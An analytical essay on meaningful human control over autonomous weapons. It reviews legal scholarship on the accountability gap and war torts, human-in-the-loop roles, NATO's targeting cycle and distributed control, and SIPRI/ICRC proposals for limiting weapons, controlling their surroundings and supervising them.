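*War Torts* opens with a case in which an autonomous weapon armed with torpedoes patrols a fixed area in search of enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. Crootof considers such accidents inevitable in the long run, because complex software contains errors and nobody can test it in every situation that might arise.

Perhaps no one can be punished for the deaths. The campaign group Human Rights Watch warned of this "accountability gap" in *Mind the Gap* (2015), which concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for people involved in using fully autonomous weapons. In 2016 it published *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* with the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. The paper argued that requiring meaningful human control over weapons would avoid the gap, because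 courts could then hold someone liable.

Crootof disagrees, because a war crime generally requires wilful action, meaning intent or recklessness, and recklessness means knowingly accepting the possibility of a harmful result. A commander who sends a weapon into a city knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers clearly meets this requirement. The case is harder when a trained and well-informed operator launches a well-tested weapon that nearly always behaves as expected, and it still sinks the cruise ship. MHC would help a court identify the person in control, but that person would not be guilty of a war crime.

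Command responsibility does not solve the problem either. It makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a weapon has no intentions and cannot commit a crime. The superior must also have known, or had reason to know, what was likely to happen. Crootof argues that general knowledge that a weapon is unpredictable is not enough, because if it were, every commander would always be on notice that human soldiers might commit crimes.

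Others have suggested punishing commanders for negligence, meaning failure to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Crootof objects that lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal. Prosecutors would then either bring no cases or seem to choose them for political reasons.

Crootof is right about the hard case, but a duty of control could narrow the accountability gap. An officer who knows that the rules require an up-to-date picture of the area, and launches without one, has knowingly taken a risk and is much closer to recklessness. The duty would make some hard cases easier, though it would not cover a careful operator who was simply unlucky. Bo goes further and argues that accountability gaps for mistakes in war are not inevitable, whether or not AI caused the mistakes.

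### War torts

Crootof would handle the hard case by making the state pay. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, even if nobody committed a crime. In 2016 she defined "war torts" as serious violations of IHL for which a state is responsible. For autonomous weapons she proposed strict liability, so the state using the weapon would owe compensation even if everyone had taken proper care.

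Under this system, victims would not have to work out whether a programmer, a manufacturer or an officer was at fault. Strict liability would also give governments a reason to use autonomous weapons less often. If governments could avoid paying by being careful, they would have little reason to ask whether they needed the weapon at all.

Crootof suggests that governments are more willing to pay compensation than to accept moral blame. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew authorised the system to fire despite data suggesting that the aircraft was not a threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but never admitted fault. Crootof argues that governments might accept responsibility more readily if the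 law clearly separated torts from crimes.

Getting states to submit to such a system would be difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and in 2016 China, France, Russia and the United States did not accept its compulsory jurisdiction. Crootof's most ambitious suggestion is a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims, but this would also require the agreement of the governments that own the weapons.

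The 2016 proposal also left out many victims, because an accidental strike on civilians does not always violate IHL. Crootof's later article with the same main title, *War Torts* (2022), points out that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians it affects. *Implementing War Torts* (2023) works out the elements of a claim, including the necessary level of harm, the possible defences and the remedies, for a system meant to cover "all civilian harms in armed conflict". By then the proposal was no longer specific to autonomous weapons.

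### What a person in the loop is for

People were in the loop on the *Vincennes* and still shot down the airliner. Crootof examined this kind of failure with two other American law professors, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). The paper covers laws that place a person in a decision that an algorithm helps to make, in fields from medicine to war. The three took no position on whether people should leave such decisions to machines, partly, they admit, because they generally cannot agree with each other.

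They describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from a type of list, dating from 1951, of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Machines are fast and consistent, for example, while people cope better with the unexpected. Policymakers fall into the trap when they conclude that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. It may instead combine their weaknesses. People defer too readily to the machine's output (automation bias), lose skills they no longer practise, and receive control too late to use it. In sixteen known cases, Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver less than one second before a crash.

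Taking over from a machine can also cause an accident. In 2017 the captain of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations without realising it. The ship collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died.

The article recommends that lawmakers decide what the person is there to do before they require one. It lists nine kinds of role: corrective, resilience, justificatory, dignitary, accountability, stand-in, friction, "warm body" and interface. A person who is supposed to correct a munition's choice of target needs time and a source of information other than the munition. A person who is there only so that somebody is accountable needs neither, and may take the blame for a badly designed system. Someone who provides friction slows the attack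 down, which is useful before a strike on a building but could be fatal when a missile is approaching a ship. "Meaningful human control" does not specify which of these roles it requires. Jovana Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, likewise argues that workable policies for AI in war need a careful classification of the ways people can exercise control.

These findings support the floor better than the bomber example does. In 2016 Crootof argued that too much control could deprive armies of accurate weapons. The 2023 article shows that adding a person can also make the system itself more dangerous if its designers have not given that person a job they can do.

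Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, applied this reasoning to a missile strike on an elementary school in Iran, which by her account killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. Some people initially speculated that AI was to blame. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), on the blog Opinio Juris, reported that the US Department of Defense had still issued no official statement as of July, while press reports indicated that AI had played some part in the operation.

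Crootof thought how the Pentagon chose targets mattered more than whether it used AI. She wrote that putting a person in the loop "is not a solution". She cited a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. After 2022, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such mistakes, but it later eliminated their posts.

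In the same article she judged generative AI far too unreliable for use with autonomous weapons. While that remains true, armed forces cannot use the floor to argue against strict control of such weapons, because strict control would not sacrifice any gain in accuracy. She proposed overhauling the military's whole process for selecting targets.

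## Ekelhof: control spread across the military targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof looks for human control in the military targeting process, the same process that Crootof wanted the Pentagon to overhaul. By the time a pilot releases a bomb, other people have usually chosen the target, checked it against the law and estimated the harm to civilians. Ekelhof argues that the debate about MHC focuses too much on the person who launches the weapon and too little on the people who made the earlier decisions.

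### Fieldwork among targeting staff

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on fieldwork as well as military manuals. Ekelhof took part in targeting courses, conferences and wargames, and observed exercises and simulations. She also held interviews and informal conversations with more than 50 practitioners, including intelligence officers, planners, weapons specialists, legal advisers, operators and commanders. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research, and the defence ministry cleared the information for publication.

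Fieldwork like this can show how staff divide the work and what each person knows, which manuals often leave out. For example, Ekelhof found little written about what aircrews do on a mission and learned most of it from interviews.

Ekelhof's research is weaker evidence of how well the process works. Courses and exercises show what staff are supposed to do, but perhaps not what they do when exhausted in the third week of a war. Ekelhof keeps her interviewees anonymous, so outsiders cannot verify their accounts, and she does not measure how often a legal or intelligence check catches a mistake. She also describes NATO, so her findings may not apply to an army without targeting boards and staff lawyers. Finally, knowing what armed forces do does not settle how much control they ought to have.

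### NATO's six phases

NATO uses "targeting" to mean a cycle in which staff decide what to affect, why, and by what means. The means can include electronic warfare or an information campaign as well as bombs.

Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a representative, decides that military action is necessary. It sets political goals and restrictions and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, must go back to the Council before attacking anything outside those sets, according to Roorda (2015) in *NATO's Targeting Process*.

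| Phase | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Objectives** | Staff turn political goals into military tasks | The joint force commander, working with the commanders of the land, air, sea and special forces |
| **2. Target development** | Staff investigate possible targets and put them on a list in order of priority | The joint force commander, advised by a board |
| **3. Capabilities analysis** | Specialists match each target with a weapon or non-violent means and estimate civilian harm | Specialists recommend; the commander decides in phase 4 |
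| **4. Decision and assignment** | The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to particular forces | The joint force commander |
| **5. Planning and execution** | The assigned unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out | The unit's commander approves the mission, and the operator carries it out |
| **6. Assessment** | Staff examine whether the attack was effective and lawful | Staff report their findings, which feed into phase 1 |

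In practice the phases overlap, and staff return to earlier ones as circumstances change. The debate about autonomous weapons mostly concerns phase 5, the only phase in which forces fire weapons.

### How a target gets onto the list

Ekelhof examines phase 2 most closely because she thinks people really select targets in this phase. It has five tasks: analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritisation.

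In the analysis, specialists study a whole system, such as an enemy's air defences, to find the parts whose loss would matter most. This can take many months. Ekelhof's example is an oil refinery, where a bomb in the wrong place could start a large fire, endanger the population and damage the plant beyond repair. The staff might need someone who knows refineries and an expert in disabling one without explosives.

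Vetting checks that the intelligence is right and that the target still does what the analysts think it does. For example, insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre but leave a week later, and local people may then start to return. Validation then assesses whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, and what would happen without an attack.

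The land, air, sea and special forces nominate validated targets for a joint list, but listing a target does not authorize an attack on it. Working groups review the targets again and present them to a board that includes legal and political advisers. The commander approves, rejects or suspends each one.

When staff know about a target early enough to take it through the whole cycle, NATO calls the process deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting compresses the same steps for targets that appear too late for that. Ekelhof reports that NATO members learned in the Balkans, in Libya and in the campaign against Islamic State that they could easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Forces then mostly react to targets as they appear, so the careful checks of phase 2 may be weakest in a large, fast war, when commanders have the most reason to want autonomous weapons.

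Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her analysis because militaries do not run an elaborate targeting process when a missile is approaching. Her account therefore does not cover guns such as Phalanx, although missile defence is the most common use of autonomous weapons today.

### A bomb dropped through cloud

In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, Ekelhof tests the idea of MHC on a routine mission without autonomous weapons. A pilot flies an F-16 fighter at night in heavy rain and thick cloud. The aircraft is armed with JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to set coordinates. Commanders approved the target, a military compound, before take-off.

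The pilot's briefing material describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the exact aim points, the recommended weapons and a weather forecast. It also includes an estimate that the risk to civilians is low, provided the pilot takes the prescribed precautions. The mission then has six steps.

1. **Find.** The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. This is mainly navigation.
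2. **Fix.** A crew would normally use sensors to confirm the target. This pilot cannot see it through the cloud and has to trust the aircraft's systems, the bombs' guidance and the staff who validated the target.
3. **Track.** The compound does not move, so there is little to do.
4. **Target.** This step covers the law, civilian harm and the danger to friendly forces, but staff have already dealt with all three. The pilot only has to load the coordinates and the course, angle and speed of impact, and may have permission to strike without radioing for approval, because the risk to civilians is low.
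5. **Engage.** The computer suggests the best moment to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb steers itself to the coordinates.
6. **Assess.** The pilot may be able to report only that the bomb hit. Other people have to find out what it did.

At no point does the pilot gather intelligence about the target or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

### Was the pilot in control?

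One could easily argue that the pilot lacked meaningful control. The pilot pressed the switch when the computer advised it, without ever seeing the compound, and Ekelhof cites Article 36's point about pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompt. ICRAC's demand for full awareness of the target area would rule out the mission.

But the pilot also knew what the target was and what the bomb should do to it, and released the bomb to bring about that result. Ekelhof accepts that this could count as an informed decision if the briefing gave the pilot enough information to ensure that the attack was lawful. Horowitz and Scharre would probably agree, since they accept that a pilot can rely on other people's work.

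The case for control is stronger than the case against it, because the computer advised only on timing. People had chosen the compound, and the pilot knew exactly why the computer gave its signal, unlike Article 36's imaginary operator, who does not know why the light comes on.

Still, the pilot's knowledge was second-hand and could go out of date. Suppose a family took shelter in the compound an hour after the last surveillance photograph. The pilot would not see them. An analyst might, but would have to alert a commander, who would have to reach the pilot before the bomb fell. Stopping the attack would depend on people and radio links far from the aircraft.

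Ekelhof would rather ask whether the military organisation as a whole can ensure meaningful control over critical targeting decisions. She concludes that it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot had control.

### Control over targeting, and not only over weapons

Ekelhof calls this "distributed control", meaning that control is spread over many people, and sometimes technologies, in different phases of the cycle. She rejects the assumption that there is always one ultimate decision, such as the pull of a trigger. The staff who approve a target may not yet have considered which weapon to use, or whether to use one at all.

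Software can therefore affect control without being part of a weapon. In 2018, Ekelhof reported that a single video feed from a drone required at least three technicians, and that American analysts spent 80% of their time on mundane work such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet. The Pentagon had set up Project Maven to automate some of this work. She warned that software that selects footage for analysts, or labels what is in it, can influence which targets are approved. Armed forces now appear to be using more AI in decisions about targets, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation.

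She therefore wants governments to discuss autonomous targeting as well as autonomous weapons. A government could put a pilot in every cockpit and still lose control if software proposed which compounds to attack and nobody had time to check them. Looking only at the use of weapons, she writes, is like doing a jigsaw puzzle while staring at one corner "through a soda straw". She doesn't oppose the software, which could increase people's control by giving them a better understanding of the battlefield, but only if armed forces think carefully about how it changes everyone else's job.

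Ekelhof offers a way to locate control but sets no numerical or legal threshold for how much is enough. If an armed force let software vet its targets and had a person check one in ten, her account would show who had lost control and in which phase, but not whether checking one in ten was acceptable. She writes that MHC could still help to set the threshold of acceptable behaviour, as long as people apply it to the whole targeting process.

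### The last human decision

Roorda also starts from NATO's targeting cycle, but he thinks the central decision in it is the one after which people can no longer influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, this point of no return is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that its crew can reprogramme in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a vehicle or aircraft programmed to search an area for tanks and attack them, it is the launch, even if the first shot comes much later.

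Roorda says that the person who makes this decision must be convinced that the expected effects will be lawful. To be convinced, they must know the current situation, the weapon, the accuracy of the intelligence, the applicable rules and anything that might change before the weapon takes effect. Anyone who is not convinced should postpone or cancel the attack, or plan it within tighter limits. Roorda notes the paradox that a commander may restrict a weapon more the more sophisticated it is, because it is harder to know how it will respond.

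This makes distributed control easier to test. The F-16 pilot made the last decision, but almost all the knowledge needed to make it well came from other people. If those people fail to supply that knowledge before the point of no return, control has failed, no matter how many of them took part. But Roorda doesn't say how convinced the decision-maker must be. He thinks existing law already requires all of this and considers MHC redundant.

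### When many people share responsibility

Control that many people share may leave nobody responsible. If the F-16's bomb had killed the family in the compound, the analyst could say that the report was accurate when written. The lawyer relied on the analyst, the commander relied on the lawyer, and the pilot relied on all three. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, expect people accused over an autonomous weapon's actions to defend themselves similarly, by pointing to their limited roles and the weapon's unpredictable behaviour. Ekelhof herself warns that careless use of autonomous technology in targeting could lead to a lack of accountability.

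Ekelhof answers that a long process also gives people more opportunities to apply checks and balances. That is true only if the checks are independent. Suppose three reviewers each miss one error in ten. Only one error in a thousand gets past all three if they work independently, but one in ten does if the second and third simply trust the first. In the F-16 case, the pilot could not check the target at all, so the pilot's part in the mission did not make the identification more reliable.

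Boulanin and colleagues accept that several people usually control a weapon together. The difficulty, they write, is to divide the roles so that this reinforces people's power over the weapon and does not dilute it. They cite a rule from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for how many people a group of robotic vehicles needs:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer, so two drones that each carry one payload, such as a camera or a weapon, would need five people. Too few people may miss errors, while too many have trouble coordinating. The rule covers only people who supervise a system while it operates, each with a clear job such as watching the targets or the surroundings, so a lawyer who approved the mission beforehand would not count.

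### Is current practice a good model?

Ekelhof shows that human control in a routine mission is very different from the control that many diplomats and campaigners describe. This could mean that their proposals are unrealistic or that routine missions need more human control.

Ekelhof acknowledges weaknesses in the targeting process. The political goals that reach the commander can be vague, staff from many countries have to overcome differences in language and training, and mistakes happen. She quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff caught up in the daily routine may slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

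Research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan gives Ekelhof's approach some support. According to her, it found that reducing civilian casualties depends on the whole process, including planning and training, and not only on the aircraft. But the researchers also found that failures to address other factors in that process had increased the risk to civilians. The evidence suggests that she is right to examine the whole process, and that nobody should treat the practices she finds there as a standard.

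Ekelhof fears that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. Drafters should take that seriously, because a treaty that regulated only the pilot's release of a weapon would miss most of the important decisions. But rules based on an accurate understanding of targeting can still require armed forces to change how they do it.

### A place or a type of target

The F-16's bomb flew to coordinates that people had chosen, whereas an autonomous weapon strikes wherever its sensors find a match. Suppose planners want a loitering munition to destroy any air-defence radar in a certain district over the next three hours. The F-16 pilot's briefing material described one compound and gave coordinates, but these planners have only a type of object and a district. They have no aim point, and they cannot estimate the civilian harm around the target because they don't know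 which radar the munition will strike or who will be near it. At best they can estimate the worst case anywhere in the district.

Under NATO's procedures, as Roorda describes them, a target can be specific, such as "enemy vehicle X at location Y", or belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When forces come across a member of such a set, they collect more information about it and seek approval before they attack. A munition that strikes the first radar that matches its target type skips both steps, unless the approval at launch somehow covers every radar it might find.

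Boulanin and colleagues cite Ekelhof and agree that armed forces need safeguards at many levels of command. But they insist that human involvement in earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use, and they consider this the main limit on distributed control. The law requires users to judge a specific attack in its context, and the assumptions behind a plan may no longer hold when the weapon strikes.

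Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise what they call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, which treats commanders' planning as meaningful human control. They find it too permissive, of little help with targets that appear unexpectedly, and deeply problematic where there are civilians. They make a partial exception for deliberate targeting, where people have already identified and mapped the targets. A program may then select a target as long as a person approves it before the attack.

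Some critics go further. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) summarizes their view that some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for general use to be lawful, whatever commanders decide. If they are right, better planning would not help. Roorda would answer that a weapon only has to suit the situation in which someone uses it. That answer is persuasive for Phalanx at sea, but much less so for a weapon that behaves unpredictably even in familiar surroundings.

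Ekelhof has a good reply to part of this. She never claims that planning is enough, and she includes weapon use as one phase of the cycle. Her F-16 case also shows that the person who releases a weapon may make almost no legal judgement. If the mission was acceptable, other people must have been able to make that judgement earlier. Boulanin and colleagues can agree, because they count the people who plan an attack among the weapon's users.

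The F-16 case does not justify the loitering munition, however. The pilot's planners judged a particular compound in known surroundings, and the munition's planners could make a comparable judgement only if its area and time of operation were very tightly limited. Distributing control can change who makes the judgement about a target, but it does not remove the need for someone to make it.

### The British and Australian versions

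Diplomats at the CCW heard about NATO's targeting cycle from Ekelhof in April 2018, when she moderated a session on it, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018). Before that meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of NGOs, had urged states to identify the "touchpoints" between people and machines that could ensure human control. In August, Britain submitted a working paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints*. Its subtitle, as listed by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, refers to control over "weapon development and targeting cycles". The British version is therefore broader than Ekelhof's and includes the engineers who build the weapon.

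The campaigners wanted touchpoints to form part of a new treaty. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, said Britain thought existing international law was sufficient to govern weapons from design to disposal, but it welcomed Britain's willingness to discuss how to ensure human control. UNA-UK listed Australia among five states that strongly opposed work on any new measure, even a political declaration.

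Australia presented its paper *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* in March 2019, at a session covered in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. According to its Permanent Mission in Geneva, Australia considers a ban premature and wants the talks to start from how modern militaries exercise control. It also argues that an uncontrolled or unpredictable system could not logically be useful to an armed force. Landmines are a counterexample, since armies laid them for decades although nobody could control whom they killed.

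Like Ekelhof, Britain and Australia look beyond the operator. She uses distributed control to show that the debate has overlooked important decisions, including ones that software may soon influence. The two countries use it to argue that existing law and procedures can already deal with autonomous weapons, which her research does not establish.

Britain has kept to this approach. It told the UN in 2023 that it builds in accountability at every stage, from the first concept through legal assessment to the decision to deploy, and that the level of human involvement would vary with the context and the system. In 2024 it said that human judgement would "always be necessary throughout the development and use" of autonomous weapons. That requirement excludes Crootof's State Z, which relies on programming alone, but a single human judgement at launch might satisfy it, however long the weapon then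 searched for a target.

The NGO Article 36 saw the same weakness in another British paper, on the human role in autonomous warfare. In its *Letter to the UK government*, it agreed that control matters throughout a weapon's life, but worried that Britain's approach might focus too heavily on early research and development. It wanted more attention to how people would keep control in operations.

The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment, and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) was blunter, describing Pentagon policy as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that are programmed to make decisions related to targeting. According to the paper, the machine itself does not need to assess whether a target is lawful.

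### Control over a weapon's whole life

Other researchers have extended Ekelhof's approach to the people who design and test a weapon. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a hypothetical drone that requests its operator's permission to strike a vehicle in a remote place, fifteen seconds before the vehicle will enter a residential area. The operator is still thinking when the drone, having received no answer, fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants.

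Trabucco argues that people should examine the control exercised by the developers who set the limits on the drone's behaviour and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas, as well as by the operator. She divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement. Designers can influence an operator's choice even through the way the display presents information. An operator may react differently to a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to a one-in-twenty chance that it is not.

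Trabucco's example supports both sides of the argument about the point of use. The decisive mistake happened long before the strike, when somebody allowed the drone to fire if it got no answer. But a simple rule at the point of use forbidding the drone to fire without an answer would have prevented the strike. Trabucco doesn't claim that control at the three stages amounts to MHC, or that any one stage matters most, so her account sets no minimum either.

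Designers do have a special role because they act first. An article from the Lieber Institute, also at West Point, calls the operator a "latecomer" who can have meaningful influence only if the weapon's design allows it. An officer cannot abort an attack if the engineers left out the radio link. Similarly, Ekelhof's targeting staff can restrict a munition to one valley only if it can recognise the boundary.

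It is less clear whether life-cycle schemes work in practice. In a Radboud University thesis, Schipper (2025) noted that nobody had tested one such model, the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, in a military setting. Schipper used three policy documents and eleven interviews with operational, legal and technical staff to examine whether it would suit the Dutch army. A study of that size can reveal practical obstacles, but it can't show whether the framework would prevent unlawful strikes.

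Boulanin and colleagues offer the most useful way to connect the stages. They take a list from the CCW's 2018 expert group that runs from early studies through development, acquisition, deployment and use to the assessment afterwards. They start with a specific attack, ask what the weapon's users need to know and do, and work backwards, whereas diplomats have tended to treat the stages as a sequence in which each matters equally. If an officer must be able to limit a munition to one valley for ten minutes, engineers must build in both limits, testers must show that they work, and instructors must teach the officer how to set them.

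## Boulanin and colleagues: three kinds of control measure

Boulanin and colleagues argued that users need reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and must exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack. They described three kinds of measure that can help: limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings, and arrangements for people to supervise it and step in. In 2021 the ICRC turned these measures into proposals for new law.

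### Where the proposals came from

Boulanin and Moa Peldán Carlsson worked at SIPRI and Neil Davison at the ICRC. Netta Goussac, a lawyer, moved from the ICRC to SIPRI in 2020. They based their study on the two-day Stockholm workshop of 2019 and on further research, which drew on earlier surveys of weapons in service. They thank 29 speakers and participants by name, including Ekelhof and Richard Moyes of Article 36.

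The workshop used fictional but realistic scenarios of attacks on land, at sea and in the air. They differed in details such as whether civilians might be present, what the target profile covered, how good the sensors were and how long the weapon could loiter. The exercise helped show how the control people need over a weapon changes with the circumstances. Nobody tested a weapon, so it could not show how often any measure prevents an unlawful strike. The four researchers drew the conclusions themselves and do not present them as a consensus among the participants.

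### Numbers, context and predictability

Boulanin and colleagues sort the difficulties of obeying IHL with an autonomous weapon into three challenges.

The "numbers" challenge is that the law requires judgements, but the weapon works with measurements. A sensor can measure the heat of an engine, but not how much the loss of one vehicle would hurt the enemy. If users rely on technical indicators alone, nobody weighs that military gain against the civilian harm.

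The "context" challenge is that such judgements go out of date, for example when an army returns a borrowed bus to civilian use. The facts can change between programming and activation, and again between activation and the strike.

The "predictability" challenge arises because IHL requires people to limit a weapon's effects, which they can do only if they can foresee those effects. Changing surroundings make the effects of any autonomous weapon hard to foresee, and they are harder to foresee if the weapon adapts through machine learning after activation. Critics call such weapons "unpredictable by design".

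Better technology may ease one of these problems and leave the others. Suppose a munition could recognise one type of rocket launcher without error. Its users could predict what it would strike, but they would still have to decide whether destroying a launcher was worth the likely harm to people nearby. The munition might also find the launcher just after a crowd had gathered around it.

### Certainty and judgement

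Boulanin and colleagues derive a two-part requirement from these challenges. Users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific environment of use, so they need to understand both the weapon and that environment. They must also exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack, which requires effective influence over how the weapon functions in it.

An officer can satisfy one part without the other. Suppose a navy sends a munition every morning over a closed stretch of sea where it could strike only enemy warships. The officers may be almost certain of the effects, but they are not exercising judgement if they launch it by routine, without asking whether that day's attack is lawful or necessary. An officer who thinks hard about an attack with a weapon that keeps changing its own behaviour is exercising judgement, but cannot be certain of the effects.

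The demand for judgement is partly ethical. An autonomous weapon separates a person's decision from its consequences in time, space and understanding. Someone who chooses a target can also decide to spare it, even when the law permits the attack. A programmer could set the weapon to hold fire when its camera detects a white flag, but the four researchers argue that this would not restore a person's freedom to adapt the decision to the situation. They note that a strict version of this view, which they do not adopt, would require a person to reason about every use of force. It would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that strike missiles and other unmanned military objects.

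Boulanin and colleagues word the whole requirement cautiously, as the one they would choose if there had to be a single guiding rule. The two camps at their workshop disagreed about how much control is enough, but both expected users to control at least the weapon's settings, its surroundings and how people and the weapon interact.

### Limits on the weapon

The most direct limit is on what the weapon may strike. Designers can restrict it to a type of object, such as incoming missiles, and make the target profile more specific by combining heat with weight, speed or shape. For example, adding a vehicle's outline to a profile based on engine heat may prevent it from matching a tractor. But a narrower profile does not help when only an object's use changes, because a bus returned to civilian use looks the same as before. Programmers can also add a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and areas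 where civilians are likely to be, although the list can be no more accurate than the map it is based on.

Limits on where and for how long the weapon operates reduce the number of things it can encounter. Engineers may build these limits in, or users may impose them by fixing the weapon in place, steering it by remote control or switching it on only briefly.

Users also need to know and limit the weapon's effects, including the type and number of munitions it can release. Unlike a munition with one small warhead, an aircraft with twelve missiles may repeat an error before anyone notices it.

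Finally, fail-safes can stop the weapon, return it to a set area or destroy it if it malfunctions or exceeds its limits of time and place. But a munition that destroys itself over a village may hurt the people the fail-safe was meant to protect.

Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon are enough to ensure lawful use, because most battlefields are too complex and change too quickly.

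### Control over the surroundings

Armed forces can use an autonomous weapon where there are no civilians, or they can try to keep civilians out. At sea and in the air, they can declare and enforce an exclusion zone for civilian ships and aircraft. On land, they can put up fences and signs or broadcast warnings. They already use such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences.

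Landmines show how badly barriers and warnings can fail. People cannot supervise a mine once they have laid it, so armies relied on fences, landmarks and warning signs. But a warning helps only people who receive it, understand it and have somewhere else to go. These measures did not protect civilians adequately, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

Exclusion zones also do not help wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are legally protected from attack but are already inside the area. In towns it may be impossible to keep civilians out. Even when an exclusion zone works, users still have to make their own judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions.

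### Supervision, intervention and training

A supervisor can veto a strike, abort the mission, switch the weapon off or take over its controls. All of this depends on a communication link, useful sensors and a display that the supervisor can understand. Live video shows what is standing next to a target, while a radar screen may show only a symbol.

Delay also matters, because the time between a person's command and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. A vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in thirty seconds, so a supervisor with a thirty-second delay may be reacting to a scene that has already changed.

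People are also poor at watching machines for long periods, and they may trust a system too much (automation bias) or too little. Boulanin and colleagues therefore reject supervision as the only safeguard. They cite research that people concentrate better when actively searching for something than when monitoring, and conclude that direct remote control of targeting may be preferable where there is time. Missile defence is an exception because people react too slowly. For the remaining cases, they pass on advice from engineers, such as displaying how accurate the system's information is likely to be.

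Training has to cover how the weapon works where people will use it, what it cannot do, and how to handle rare situations. Users must also learn from experience when to trust it. They need to keep practising because unused skills fade.

### Four ways to choose a target

Adapting a scheme by Amoroso and others, Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four types of deliberation about targets:

1. Users deliberate about the target before every use of force.
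2. The system provides a list of targets, and users choose which ones to attack.
3. The system selects a target, and users must approve the attack.
4. The system selects and attacks a target, but users can veto or cancel the attack.

Type 1 weapons are remote-controlled, and type 4 weapons are autonomous. Types 2 and 3 count as remote-controlled only if users deliberate about the specific target. If users rubber-stamp the computer's suggestions, the four researchers regard the system as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

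The same equipment can therefore be autonomous on one day and not on the next. An operator who studies three suggested targets in a shift may control the attacks, but the same operator approving three hundred almost certainly does not. A treaty that classified weapons by their design alone would miss this difference. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) compares how the two technologies affect people's role in decisions about force and where existing policies apply to each.

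The four types leave out weapons that nobody can stop after launch, but the 2020 study accepts that unsupervised attacks on objects might be tolerable in some narrow circumstances.

### How the mix changes

The right combination of measures depends on the weapon, the environment and the user. A weapon that moves, searches for a long time or uses complex software needs tighter limits than a simple one fixed in place. An environment is more demanding if users cannot predict it, observe it or keep civilians out of it. Users differ in how well they understand the weapon and how much they can attend to at once.

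Where one kind of control is weak, the others have to make up for it. A ship's crew cannot assess dozens of incoming missiles one by one, so the limits on its gun's targets and operating environment must be stricter. A munition that spends hours searching for a target needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area and reliable fail-safes.

Enemies will try to disrupt these arrangements. If a crew plans to supervise a munition by radio, for example, the enemy may jam the link and leave the munition unsupervised over its target area. Boulanin and colleagues advise planning for this by restricting the type of target and including a fail-safe. By this reasoning, a military should count supervision as a safeguard only if the weapon would still be acceptable when supervision fails.

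Weapons that target people need the most control. A soldier can surrender or suffer a disabling wound within seconds, and a civilian can join or leave the fighting just as fast. Limits on the weapon and its surroundings are unlikely to remove the risk of an unlawful strike, so Boulanin and colleagues conclude that supervision, or even direct control, is probably necessary in all circumstances. A weapon under direct control is no longer autonomous, and a supervised weapon would have to stop whenever its link failed. Boulanin and colleagues do not draw the conclusion about link failure, but it follows from what they say about jamming. Having to stop would remove one of the main military attractions of autonomy, which is that the weapon can keep working without a link.

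### How certain is "reasonably certain"?

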